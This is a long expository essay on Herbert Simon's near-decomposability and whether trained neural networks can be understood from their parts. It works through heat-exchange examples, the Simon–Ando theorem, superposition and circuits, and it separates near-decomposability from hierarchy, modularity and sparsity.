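# Near-decomposability and hierarchical modularity: when a neural network can be understood from its parts

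## Simon's claim and the networks it is applied to

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak but nonzero interactions between groups. Herbert Simon, then professor of administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, described this property in the early 1960s and argued that it does much to explain why people can understand complicated things at all. His argument now bears on artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, because researchers who try to explain how these networks work do so one piece at a time. This approach raises the question of whether understanding every part of a network would mean understanding the network as a whole.

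An invented example shows how the answer could be no. Suppose that a network labels 95 per cent of a set of photographs correctly, and that two of its parts, A and B, can each do the same job. One researcher switches off only A, another switches off only B, and the score stays at 95 both times. Each reasonably concludes that the network can do without the part they studied. But when both parts are switched off, the score drops to 60. Neither researcher predicted this, because the effect of removing A depends on whether B is still there. "Interaction" here means that dependence, and its size in this example is the 35 points lost only when both parts are off.

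### Complexity and hierarchy

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) roughly defined a complex system as a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way. The whole is more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that its behavior is hard to work out, even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon did not intend this as a metaphysical claim. He wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist", meaning that someone can believe the parts determine everything and still be unable to work out the whole from them.

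Simon observed that much of the complexity in the world takes the form of hierarchy. He used the word for any system made of subsystems, which are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level that the investigator treats as elementary. His use doesn't imply bosses and subordinates, as ordinary speech does. The choice of lowest level depends on the inquiry. One biologist treats the cell as elementary and another the protein molecule, while for some purposes an astronomer can treat a whole star as elementary.

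An animal is a hierarchy in this sense. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and each cell has a nucleus, a membrane and other parts. Human society is another, with families inside villages or tribes and those inside larger groupings. The organelles of a cell are visible as separate lumps in space, but to find the groups in a society, Simon proposed charting who talks to whom and looking for clusters of dense contact. He covered both cases by defining hierarchy through the intensity of interaction, and he noted that in most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are also close together. His exceptions are nerve cells and telephone wires, which carry strong and specific interactions over long distances. A neural network is also an exception, because two neurons far apart in a layer's list may work closely together. Finding its subsystems therefore requires looking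 at interactions.

Simon held that many hierarchies are also nearly decomposable. He drew on a mathematical result, which he had published with Albert Ando the year before, about how weakly linked subsystems behave over short and long periods. He argued that this structure is a major reason why people can describe and understand complex systems. He also conjectured that if there are important complex systems without hierarchy, they "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because an analyst would have to follow the interactions of their elementary parts in more detail than memory or computation allows.

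The paper became a classic. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, which introduces it in a collection of founding papers in complexity science, credits it with interweaving the notions of complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Researchers who study the mind and brain took up near-decomposability in particular. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes it as fundamental to those fields, and places systems on a continuum from mere aggregates, which can be completely decomposed, to integrated wholes, which cannot be decomposed at all. On that view, one should ask how decomposable a given system is.

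### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are inputs to the next.

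*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron responds to cars because it is connected to neurons in earlier layers that respond to wheels or car windows, with weights that favour wheels at the bottom of the image patch and windows at the top. As an invented example, suppose both weights are 1 and the constant is −1. If a photograph activates the wheel neuron at 0.9 and the window neuron at 0.8, the car neuron's value is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A bicycle, with wheels at 0.9 and no windows, gives −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

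A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on many examples. The result is an almost perfect case of Simon's pragmatic holism. Anyone with the file of weights can look up every part and connection and compute the exact output for any input, but the file does not show what any neuron is for.

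Current language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each piece of text, roughly a word, into a list of numbers. This list runs through the whole network as the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, according to *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on the 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and others that introduced much of this vocabulary. If *x* is the list before a layer and *f*(*x*) is what the layer computes, the list afterwards is *x* + *f*(*x*). For the word "bank", an early layer might add numbers that mark the river sense, and a much later layer might use them.

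This layout doesn't restrict which layers can communicate, since every later layer can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream. In practice, layers may communicate less broadly than the layout permits. *Talking Heads*, a paper on two language models, reports that layers pass features to later layers through small subspaces of the stream, which act as channels between particular layers.

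A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. A layer's activations, the outputs of its neurons at a given moment, form a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a well-known finding about arrows that stand for words. Subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives the arrow for "queen", so one direction appears to correspond to gender and another to royalty. A feature sometimes lines up with a single neuron, as with the car detector, but often it does not.

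One reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A hundred-dimensional space can hold only a hundred directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

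The pentagon arrangement causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, at 1, a measurement along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 even though the neighbouring feature is absent. Along the two further directions it gives −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a negative constant first can suppress the 0.31 as well, though this also weakens the true signal. The arrangement works because features that are mostly absent seldom occur together. When two do, their false readings can add up. Superposition thus makes features interfere with each other even when their meanings are unrelated, so a network that uses it will hardly ever be completely decomposable, and Simon's near-decomposability is the most one could hope for.

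A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a task. The wheel neurons, the window neurons, the car neuron and the weights between them make up one circuit. Researchers often test their account of a circuit by *ablation*, which means removing a part, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and seeing what changes. If the account of the car circuit is right, ablating the wheel neurons should weaken the car neuron's response to photographs of cars.

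### Studying a network one part at a time

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations how it does what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the analyst has the machine code but not the readable source. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he proposes first understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. He thinks neither step is easy. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes Olah's programme as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

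The aim, however, is to understand the whole network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the field's goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires society to know how trained systems work as a whole, and recommends strategies of discovery from the life sciences. More specifically, Elhage and colleagues want grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, which is a claim about the entire network. A complete list of features would be a large step towards such a claim, but they add that a list alone is not quite what they want, because a model that represents the world will have features for deception. It would be more useful to show that those features take no part in certain circuits, which requires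 knowing the connections too.

In practice, researchers study one feature or one circuit and assume that the findings will combine. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. Many of their circuits contain fewer than a dozen features, which makes rigorous tests possible, but they accept that a statement about a circuit is far narrower than one about the model's behaviour. They hope that, with enough effort, statements about the model's behaviour will break down into statements about circuits.

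Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges at particular angles. Each detector receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation and negative weights from those of opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues used this account to set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it behaved much like the original, which is strong evidence for the main part of the account. They also report a long tail of smaller connections to other features, and many small weights whose role they do not understand. Leaving these out is harmless if their combined effect on the detector is slight. Otherwise, the account holds only while the rest of the network happens to be mostly inactive. The size of each weight is not enough to tell which is the case, because many small influences may cancel out or add up. The explanation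 of the curve detectors therefore assumes, for one small group of neurons, roughly what near-decomposability asserts of a whole system, that outside influences are weak enough to ignore or to treat in aggregate.

Elhage and colleagues use a term close to Simon's when they write that reverse engineering needs "a property like decomposability", but they define it differently. They call activations decomposable when they break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. This is a condition on what a network represents, whereas Simon's condition concerns how strongly the parts affect one another. A network could meet their condition but not Simon's if every feature had a clear meaning and thousands of them acted jointly on each output.

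There are already signs that neural networks are hard to understand from their parts. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the question of how to divide a network into parts a core open problem, since neurons, parameters and other obvious units often have no clear role. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies the stray connections that superposition creates between features as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of a model's behaviour on one specific example to reasoning about the model more broadly, which requires combining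 separate findings.

How much these difficulties matter depends partly on whether Simon is right that people can understand a complex system only if it is nearly decomposable. It also depends on whether trained networks contain groups of parts that interact much more strongly with one another than with everything outside the group.

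## Near-decomposability as a mathematical property

To look for such groups in a network, we need to know how weak the interactions between groups must be. Simon based his answer on the mathematics of systems that change over time, and introduced it with the example of a gas. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat the molecules as independent and the system as decomposable. In a denser gas, the forces between molecules start to matter, and treating the molecules as independent is only a first approximation. Simon offered the theory of nearly decomposable systems as a second approximation for such cases.

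### The heated building

Simon imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into several cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely across cubicles and rooms. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

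Simon measured the interaction between two cubicles, *i* and *j*, by a coefficient *r*ᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat flows from one to the other per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside a room, and small if a room wall separates them. If the coefficients are written in a matrix with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon called a matrix nearly decomposable if no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε.

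He summed up the behaviour of such systems in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In the building, each room first settles to its own average temperature, almost independently of the other rooms. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, because each room now affects its neighbours only through its average temperature.

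A building with two rooms and two cubicles in each is enough to check both propositions. Suppose that the exchange rate is 1 within a room and ε between every pair of cubicles in different rooms:

| | Cubicle 1 | Cubicle 2 | Cubicle 3 | Cubicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cubicle 1** | – | 1 | ε | ε |
| **Cubicle 2** | 1 | – | ε | ε |
| **Cubicle 3** | ε | ε | – | 1 |
| **Cubicle 4** | ε | ε | 1 | – |

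If *T*₁ is the temperature of cubicle 1, and so on, then *T*₁ changes at the rate (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + ε(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + ε(*T*₄ − *T*₁). Subtracting the matching expression for cubicle 2 cancels *T*₃ and *T*₄ and leaves −(2 + 2ε)(*T*₁ − *T*₂), so the difference between the two cubicles decays at the rate 2 + 2ε. The same subtraction for the two rooms' average temperatures shows that the gap between them decays at the rate 4ε. A quantity that decays at the rate *k* has fallen to e^(−*kt*) of its starting value by time *t*.

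Let ε be 0.01, so that the rates are 2.02 within rooms and 0.04 between them, and let the four cubicles start at 30, 10, 12 and 8 degrees. The cubicles in the first room differ by 20 degrees, and the room averages, 20 and 10, differ by 10. At time 3, the cubicle difference has fallen to 0.05 degrees, while the gap between the rooms is still 8.9. At time 100, the cubicle difference is effectively zero and the gap is 0.18 degrees, with both rooms close to the overall average of 15.

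The proposition about the short run holds reasonably well. Someone who ignored the second room would predict that the cubicles in the first room are at 20.02 and 19.98 degrees at time 3. Their true temperatures are 19.46 and 19.41. The predicted difference between the cubicles is close to the true one, but both predicted temperatures are about half a degree too high.

The proposition about aggregates holds exactly here because the four links are equal, so *T*₃ and *T*₄ affect the first room only through their sum. If the second room had started at 20 and 0 instead of 12 and 8, the temperatures in the first room would have been the same. Suppose instead that heat passes between the rooms only through a wall between cubicles 2 and 3, at a rate of 0.04, the sum of the four old links. At the start, cubicle 3 is at 12 degrees and cubicle 2 at 10, so heat flows from the second room into the first.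 Someone who knew only the averages would predict the opposite, because the first room is 10 degrees warmer on average. After the cubicles have evened out within each room, the averages give the right direction and very nearly the right rate, which is why Simon restricted the proposition to the long run.

With ε = 1, both rates equal 4. The cubicle difference and the gap between rooms shrink in step, and at no time is one thermometer per room enough to describe the building. Between these cases, the property fades gradually:

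| ε | Decay rate within rooms | Decay rate between rooms | Ratio | Cubicle difference left when the room gap has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.002 | 0.004 | 500.5 | practically none |
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 | practically none |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 50% |

### The Simon–Ando theorem

The starting temperatures in the example are the sum of four patterns. The first is a uniform 15 degrees. The second adds 5 degrees throughout the first room and subtracts 5 throughout the second. The third adds 10 degrees to cubicle 1 and subtracts 10 from cubicle 2, and the fourth adds 2 to cubicle 3 and subtracts 2 from cubicle 4. Each pattern keeps its shape over time, and only its size can change. Such a pattern is called an eigenvector, and the factor by which it is multiplied in one time step is its eigenvalue. With ε = 0.01 and steps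 of length 1, the eigenvalues are 1 for the uniform pattern, 0.96 for the difference between the rooms and 0.13 for each difference between cubicles.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved that nearly decomposable systems behave this way in general. Such a system obeys *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*), where *x* lists all its variables and the matrix *A* equals *A*\* + ε*C*. *A*\* contains only the blocks, with zeros everywhere else, and ε*C* contains the weak links. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues state the result as two theorems in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. The first concerns the patterns inside blocks that die away as each block settles. For any tolerance, a small enough ε keeps the difference between these patterns and those the blocks would have in isolation below that tolerance. The second theorem divides time into stages. Each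 block first settles internally, then stays for a while in its own equilibrium, then moves as a unit under the influence of the other blocks, and finally joins them in an equilibrium of the whole system.

The separate stages come from the matrix's eigenvalues. If ε is zero, each room keeps its average temperature forever, so the matrix has two eigenvalues of exactly 1, one for each room. The eigenvalues for temperature differences between cubicles in the same room are about 0.14. Eigenvalues change continuously with a matrix's entries, so a small ε moves them only slightly. One of the two stays at 1, since the building as a whole still loses no heat, and the other falls to just below 1. The eigenvalues for the cubicle differences stay far below both. Repeated multiplication turns this gap into a separation in time, because 0.13 to the tenth power is about a billionth, while 0.96 to the tenth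 power is still about two thirds. If settling inside blocks were also slow, there would be no gap, and a small ε would not produce separate stages.

In the theorem, one chooses a tolerance first, and ε then has to be small enough for it. In the example with ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the cubicle difference drops below a tenth of its starting value at time 1.1, and the gap between rooms does not shrink by a tenth until time 2.6. Between those times, one can treat each room as both settled and isolated. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, no such period exists, because the rooms have lost 5 per cent of their gap by time 1.3 and the cubicles need until 1.5 to settle. Reducing ε to 0.001 at the same tolerance restores the period, which then runs from about 1.5 to 12.8. Whether a system is nearly decomposable thus depends on the accuracy someone wants, so two researchers with different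 standards could correctly classify the same matrix differently.

Shpak and colleagues also distinguish decomposability from aggregability. A system is decomposable while its blocks behave independently, and aggregable while one number per block is enough to describe it. Before the temperature evens out within each room, the building is decomposable but not aggregable, because the rooms behave independently but describing them still takes every thermometer reading. Long afterwards, it is aggregable but no longer decomposable, because one temperature per room is enough but the rooms now affect each other. *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* similarly argues that the subsystems' aggregate dependence on one another is just as important as their independence, which people naturally focus on.

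*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the theorem for matrices of probabilities, such as one for a person wandering at random among the cubicles. Each row of the matrix gives the chances of moving from one cubicle to each of the others in a single step, and the *k*th power of the matrix gives the chances after *k* steps. After fairly few steps, the rows within each diagonal block become almost identical, so the person's position within the starting room hardly depends on the starting cubicle. Much later, all the rows of the matrix become identical, and the person's position no longer depends on the starting room either.

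Simon and Ando wanted to predict an economy's long-run equilibrium from observations over a short period, as Meyer and Wessell (2010) explain in *Stochastic Data Clustering*. Meyer and Wessell illustrate this with three small countries whose companies trade heavily at home and a little across borders. The theorem also gave economists a justification for the common shortcut of studying one market and ignoring its weak links to the rest.

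Meyer and Wessell used the theorem in reverse. They let a system run and used its behaviour to find its unknown blocks, whereas the theorem starts with known blocks and predicts how the system will change. In their setting, variables in the same block have nearly equal values once the block has settled, so they look for values that are close together. In the building example, an analyst without a floor plan could likewise use the thermometer readings at time 3 to work out which cubicles share a room. Someone studying a neural network also starts without knowing which parts form blocks.

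The theorem covers only linear systems, in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values. Shpak and colleagues applied it to evolution, where populations might settle quickly around a locally successful genotype and move only slowly to a better one. They first had to convert their equations into linear form, which they could do for organisms with a single set of chromosomes. A wide range of cases met the theorem's condition when new genotypes arose by mutation at single points, if mutations were rare enough. The condition was hard to meet when genotypes arose by recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents. Neural networks are also nonlinear because of functions such as the ReLU, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

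### How the error grows

The theorem guarantees that some ε is small enough, but it does not give the approximation's error for a particular ε. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) expressed the accuracy for systems governed by probabilities as a function of the maximum coupling ε between blocks and two properties of the blocks, their conditioning (how sensitive a block's own solution is to small changes in its entries) and their indecomposability (how strongly a block's parts are coupled to one another). Courtois and Louchard (1976) analysed how accurately one can obtain the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole matrix from those of its blocks.

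Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, states that the error of Courtois's method is of order ε, which means that for small ε it is at most some constant times ε. In the building example, the forecast that ignored the second room was 0.57 degrees too high for the first room's average at time 3. If the link were ten times weaker, with ε at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the forecast would be 0.06 degrees too high, roughly a tenth of the original error. Courtois also derived a procedure for computing estimates in ε², and Truffet mentions later techniques whose error shrinks faster than ε.

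The constant can be large, depending on the properties of the blocks. Suppose the thin partition in the first room is replaced with a thick one, so that the exchange rate between its cubicles falls from 1 to 0.02, while the links between rooms stay at 0.01. The difference between the cubicles now decays at a rate of 0.06, not much faster than the 0.04 for the difference between rooms, so the first room no longer settles before the second affects it. One therefore needs evidence that the links within groups are strong, as well as evidence that the links between groups are weak.

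Near-decomposability does not guarantee better results from every method of simplifying a system. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) examines a method based on the Arnoldi iteration, which builds a smaller matrix by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the original matrix. The method has a general bound on its error, and the error for a nearly decomposable system can equal that bound.

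### Many weak links

Simon's definition limits the size of each entry outside the blocks, but not the number of such entries. This makes no difference in a building with two small rooms, but it does in a large building. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with two cubicles each, and every cubicle exchanges heat with every cubicle in every other room at a rate of 0.01. Each link between rooms is still a hundred times weaker than the link inside a room. But each cubicle now has one link of strength 1 to its neighbour and 1,998 links of 0.01 to cubicles in other rooms, which add up to almost 20. Differences within rooms decay at a rate of 21.98 and differences between rooms at 20, so the two rates are barely separated. To restore the ratio of about 50 between these rates in the two-room building, the links between rooms would have to be about 0.00002.

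The theorem still holds, because for any fixed number of rooms there is a small enough ε. But we can't conclude that the blocks are nearly independent just because the individual entries are small.

Heat coefficients are never negative, so their effects on a cubicle's rate of exchange always add up. A neural network's weights can be positive or negative, so their total effect also depends on their signs. Suppose a neuron receives 10 links of strength 1 from inside its group and 10,000 links of strength 0.01 from outside, and every neuron at the other end outputs 1. If the 10 inside links all have the same sign, they contribute 10. If the 10,000 outside links also share a sign, they contribute 100, ten times as much. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum is 0.01 times the square root of 10,000, which is 1. With the same link strengths, the outside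 influence can therefore be ten times as large as the inside one or a tenth as large, depending on the signs.

The cancellation also depends on positive and negative links being nearly balanced. If 55 per cent of the outside links are positive and 45 per cent negative, the surplus of 1,000 positive links contributes 10, as much as the whole inside group. The many small weights into the curve detectors of InceptionV1 raise this problem. A useful bound has to apply to the summed influence of everything outside a group, which in a network depends on both the weights and which neurons are active together.

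Meyer and Wessell instead divide the sum of all entries outside the blocks by the sum of all entries in the matrix, after arranging the rows and columns to make this ratio as small as possible for blocks of a given size. In the four-cubicle building with ε = 0.01, and with zeros on the diagonal, the ratio is 0.08/4.08, or about 2 per cent. If one wrongly grouped cubicle 1 with 3 and cubicle 2 with 4, it would be 99 per cent. Meyer and Wessell set no value below which a matrix counts as nearly decomposable. They mean the ratio to be compared with those for other ways of dividing the same matrix, or for other matrices that a researcher knows. They also note that finding the exact minimum is feasible only for very small problems. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split even 100 parts into two groups of 50.

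The ratio suits their matrices, which have no negative entries. A network's weights can be negative, so one would have to choose between summing their absolute values, which ignores cancellation, and measuring their combined effect for actual inputs, which may vary with the inputs.

### An exception, and how rare the property is

Simon thought that economies were nearly decomposable, except that consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. The price of a commodity depends significantly on the prices and quantities of only a few other commodities, together with a few aggregates such as the average price level. The large coefficients in these relationships mostly follow the main flows of raw materials and half-finished goods within and between industries. But households buy from nearly all sectors, so Simon concluded that the notion of decomposability needed a slight modification to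 give consumption a special role.

The modification is larger than he suggested. Suppose the two-room building gets a corridor that exchanges heat with all four cubicles at a rate of 1. With ε still at 0.01, the gap between the rooms decays at a rate of 1.04, and the differences between cubicles in the same room decay at 3.02. The ratio between the rates has fallen from 50 to about 3, even though the direct links between the rooms are as weak as before. The rooms are still nearly independent conditional on the corridor's temperature. Someone who knows that temperature at every moment can study each room nearly on its own, because the corridor carries almost all of the influence that one room has on the other. This works for a single shared part with a simple state. Following a complicated shared part could be as hard as following the whole system, and the residual stream of a transformer,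 which all its layers share, holds thousands of numbers.

Simon also admitted that near-decomposability is a strong condition, which "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems meet, and fewer as the required ε gets smaller. His illustration has eight cubicles in rooms of three, two and three, which makes 28 pairs of cubicles. If a coin toss decided whether each pair had a strong or a weak link, the chance that all links would be strong within rooms of these sizes and weak between them, for some assignment of cubicles to rooms, would be about one in a million. The chance is far smaller for larger systems.

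Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are unusual. He pointed to chemistry, where the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. If ε is set just below the strength of a covalent bond, the blocks of the matrix are the molecules. The time scales separate as well, since electrons within atoms vibrate at much higher frequencies than whole molecules do. But molecules form separate blocks because the forces that bind atoms are used up as bonds form, so that a water molecule, for example, has no capacity left for further covalent bonds. An artificial neuron has no such limit and can have a large weight to every neuron in the next layer. Since the weights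 also start out random, if a network is nearly decomposable, its layout or its training must have made it so.

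## How near-decomposability differs from hierarchy, modularity and sparsity

Near-decomposability is easy to confuse with other kinds of order. A system can have levels, clusters, few connections or parts with clear jobs and still not settle group by group the way Simon's building does. Researchers who study neural networks often measure one of these other properties. Their results are evidence of near-decomposability only to the extent that the property they measured implies it.

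### Hierarchy

Simon defined hierarchy so broadly that a diamond counts as one, because it consists of carbon atoms, which consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. But he called it a very "flat" hierarchy, because its *span*, the number of subsystems at a given level, can be indefinitely large at the level of atoms. A volume of gas is also flat, because all its molecules are directly below the whole.

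These two flat hierarchies differ greatly in how far one can study their parts separately. The molecules of a thin gas are nearly independent, but covalent bonds join every atom in a diamond to its neighbours, making the crystal a single block with no groups of intermediate size between the atom and the whole.

Simon was inconsistent about how hierarchy relates to near-decomposability. He first wrote that "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems are approximately nearly decomposable, but his summary a few pages later attributes the property to hierarchies in general. The cautious version is right, because a firm with four departments on its organisation chart is a hierarchy even if its employees deal mostly with people in other departments. Simon himself remarked that the formal hierarchy of bosses and subordinates exists only on paper. If an investigator instead identifies groups by looking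 for dense contact, as Simon proposed for societies, contact will be denser within the groups than between them, but not necessarily by much.

### Modularity

A module is a group of parts that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the system. Near-decomposability requires them to interact *much* more strongly. Suppose ε is 0.4 in the building with two rooms and four cubicles. Each cubicle exchanges heat at a rate of 1 with its neighbour in the same room and at a total rate of 0.8 with the other room, so the rooms are modules. But temperature differences within rooms decay at a rate of 2.8, and the gap between rooms decays at a rate of 1.6. When the gap has halved, 30 per cent of each difference within a room remains, so the rooms are never both settled internally and nearly isolated from each other.

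Modules also need not form a hierarchy, because they may overlap. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's paper, gives the example of labour unions and corporate political action committees, which influence the state without being contained in it. They also play roles elsewhere. For example, a business lobby can affect both a government's policies and a healthcare company's strategy.

This can happen throughout a system, as in a hypothetical firm with sixteen employees in four departments and four projects, each staffed by one person from every department. Each employee spends an hour a week with each of their three department colleagues and each of their three project colleagues. Half of everyone's contact is therefore within their department and half within their project, compared with a fifth for each if they spread their time evenly over all fifteen colleagues. Both divisions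 pick out real groups, but the departments and projects don't nest inside each other. Only measurement can settle whether groups of neurons in a language model nest or overlap in this way.

Parts that do separate tasks do not necessarily interact weakly either. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, the philosopher William Bechtel (1997) discusses the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle on the engine's flywheel carries hinged arms that swing outwards as the wheel speeds up. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms move out and opens it as they drop. The flywheel, the arms and the valve each have a job that is easy to name. But the wheel's speed sets the angle of the arms, the angle sets the valve's opening, and the opening sets the wheel's speed, so nobody could predict one part's behaviour for long without following the other two.

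Bechtel finds the same combination in the macaque visual system. Anatomists have identified 32 areas with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible, and most run in both directions. Yet recordings from single cells suggest that different areas process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel calls this weak modularity, in which components make different contributions while sharing information. The example shows that parts can divide up the work without being wired separately. But the number of connections isn't enough to establish how close the areas are to near-decomposability, because that also depends on how much influence each connection carries.

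Functional modularity means that damage to one group of parts impairs one task and spares others. The classic evidence is a *double dissociation*, in which damage to part A impairs task A but not task B, and damage to part B does the reverse. Bechtel argues that this does not prove there are two separate pathways, as some psychologists had concluded, because models of word reading have produced double dissociations within a single artificial network. He adds that the networks could do so because their parts did different processing. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that a system has specialised parts, but weak evidence that those parts work independently.

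### Sparsity and the empty world

A system is sparse if most pairs of its parts have no link, or only a negligible one. Simon proposed an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. A tolerable description of reality then needs to include only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions, and it stays short if the language lets people leave absent things unmentioned. In Simon's example, Mother Hubbard could report that her cupboard was bare without listing everything it might have contained.

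Simon presented the hypothesis as a generalisation of near-decomposability. It is weaker because it limits how many strong links there are without saying where they go. Suppose a building has 1,000 cubicles, and each exchanges heat at a rate of 1 with exactly ten others. A full description lists 5,000 links and leaves out the other 494,500 pairs. This building can have very different structures:

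- **Random links.** If the architect picks each cubicle's ten partners at random, a change in one cubicle can reach practically all the others within four steps. Temperature differences decay at rates spread from about 4 to about 16, with no gap anywhere in between. No set of cubicles settles internally long before it settles with the rest.
- **Rooms.** If the architect instead makes 100 rooms of ten cubicles, and links each cubicle to its nine roommates and to one random cubicle elsewhere, differences within rooms decay at rates between 10 and 12. Differences between rooms decay at about 1.6 at most, so each room settles well before the building does.

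The two buildings are equally sparse, and all their links are equally strong. Only the second behaves as a nearly decomposable system, even though its outside links are too strong to satisfy Simon's definition strictly. A system can also be nearly decomposable without being sparse. In the four-cubicle building with ε at 0.01, every cubicle is linked to every other.

Simon was too quick to infer separate groups from sparse links. He observed that most communication channels in an organisation connect any one person to very few others, and concluded that departmental boundaries act much like the walls of his building. That conclusion also requires most of a person's contacts to be in the same department. If every employee had ten contacts picked at random from the whole firm, each would still deal with few people, but the boundaries would hardly matter.

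Methods for finding the groups can fail for the same reason. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, sorts links by order of magnitude and groups the parts connected by the strongest links. Each group then counts as a single part, and weaker links join these into larger groups. The method recovers the rooms in Simon's building, where links inside rooms are much stronger. In the building with 100 rooms, it would put all 1,000 cubicles into one group, because all the links have the same strength. Methods that look for *communities*, groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them, are better suited to this case. Yang also measures a group's influence on an outside part by the strongest single link between them, which overlooks that many weak links can add up.

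### From aggregates to integrated systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how scientists explain complex systems by taking them apart. They rank systems by how much the system's organisation, rather than the parts themselves, determines what the parts do. The scale runs from aggregative systems through nearly decomposable and then minimally decomposable ones to integrated systems.

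In an aggregative system, the organisation of the parts makes no difference. A heap of sand, for example, weighs the same however its grains are arranged, because its weight is the sum of theirs. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, treats this as the limiting case and warns that approximations can make systems look more aggregative than they are. One of his examples is inheritance at several places on the chromosomes. Geneticists can sometimes treat each place as a separate problem, but only near a particular equilibrium and when selection and migration are weak.

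In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect one another, but each part's behavior depends mainly on what is inside it, so studying a part alone reveals most of what it does. In a minimally decomposable system, one can still identify parts and their tasks, but the rest of the system strongly influences how each part behaves. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* places at the far end systems in which strong, nonlinear interactions make the state of most parts always depend on the state of most others. That paper reserves the word "integrated" for systems that nobody can decompose, whereas Bechtel applies it to the macaque's visual system, whose areas have their own tasks.

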